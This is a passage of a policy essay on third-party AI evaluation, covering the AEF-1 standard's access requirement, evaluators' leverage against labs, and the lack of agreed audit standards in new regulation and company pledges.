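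The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". As with "appropriate" in the EU Code, a lab and an evaluator can disagree about what is "sufficient". A common minimum would still help evaluators in negotiations. A small nonprofit that asks for more time can look difficult, but if it can point to a standard that its competitors also follow, the lab will find it harder to replace it with a more compliant evaluator.

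Governments and companies are making laws and pledges before this work is finished. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation because it specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods and assessors the system would depend on. The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to choose their auditors, but there is no agreed standard for what those auditors should examine or how sure they need to be.
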